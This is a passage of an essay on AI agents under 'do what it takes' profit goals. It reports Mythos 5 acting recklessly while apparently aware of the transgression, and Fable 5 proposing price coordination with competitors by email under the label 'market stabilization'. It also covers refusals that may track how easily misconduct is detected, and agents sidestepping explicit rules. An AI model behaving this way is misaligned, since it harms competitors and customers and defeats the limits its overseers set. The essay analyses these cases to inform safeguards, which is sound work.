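Anthropic also looked for this gap inside the model and found signs that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. If so, better understanding wouldn't have helped prevent them.

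Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the models read the situation correctly. In a contest where the losers face shutdown, "do what it takes" sounds like an invitation to play rough, and people who accept that invitation in a board game haven't misunderstood it. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it gives little support to the idea that implied limits will keep people safe. Managers often use phrases like that and expect their staff to know that fraud is still forbidden. A model that takes the phrase as permission for fraud, as a player might in a game, has missed that limit.

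Some limits remained. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A pure maximiser would have claimed the money if it expected to get away with it. Andon Labs suspects that the model decides what to refuse based on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, not how much harm it would do, since fraud is easier to spot than a quiet agreement on prices. That would fit a calculating agent, but the company presents it as speculation, and Fable 5 put some of its proposals to competitors in emails, which aren't hard to spot. It may just have had more training against fraud than against cartels.

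If models don't reliably respect unstated limits, developers can state them. TechRepublic recommends adding explicit rules to any instruction to maximise profit, such as no false claims to suppliers and no price coordination with competitors. It cites a test of AI models acting as managers, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

An agent may find a way around explicit rules, just as the chess robot may find a way around its penalty for stealing computers. A rule against fixing prices would have stopped Fable 5 only if the model had classified "market stabilization" as price-fixing.
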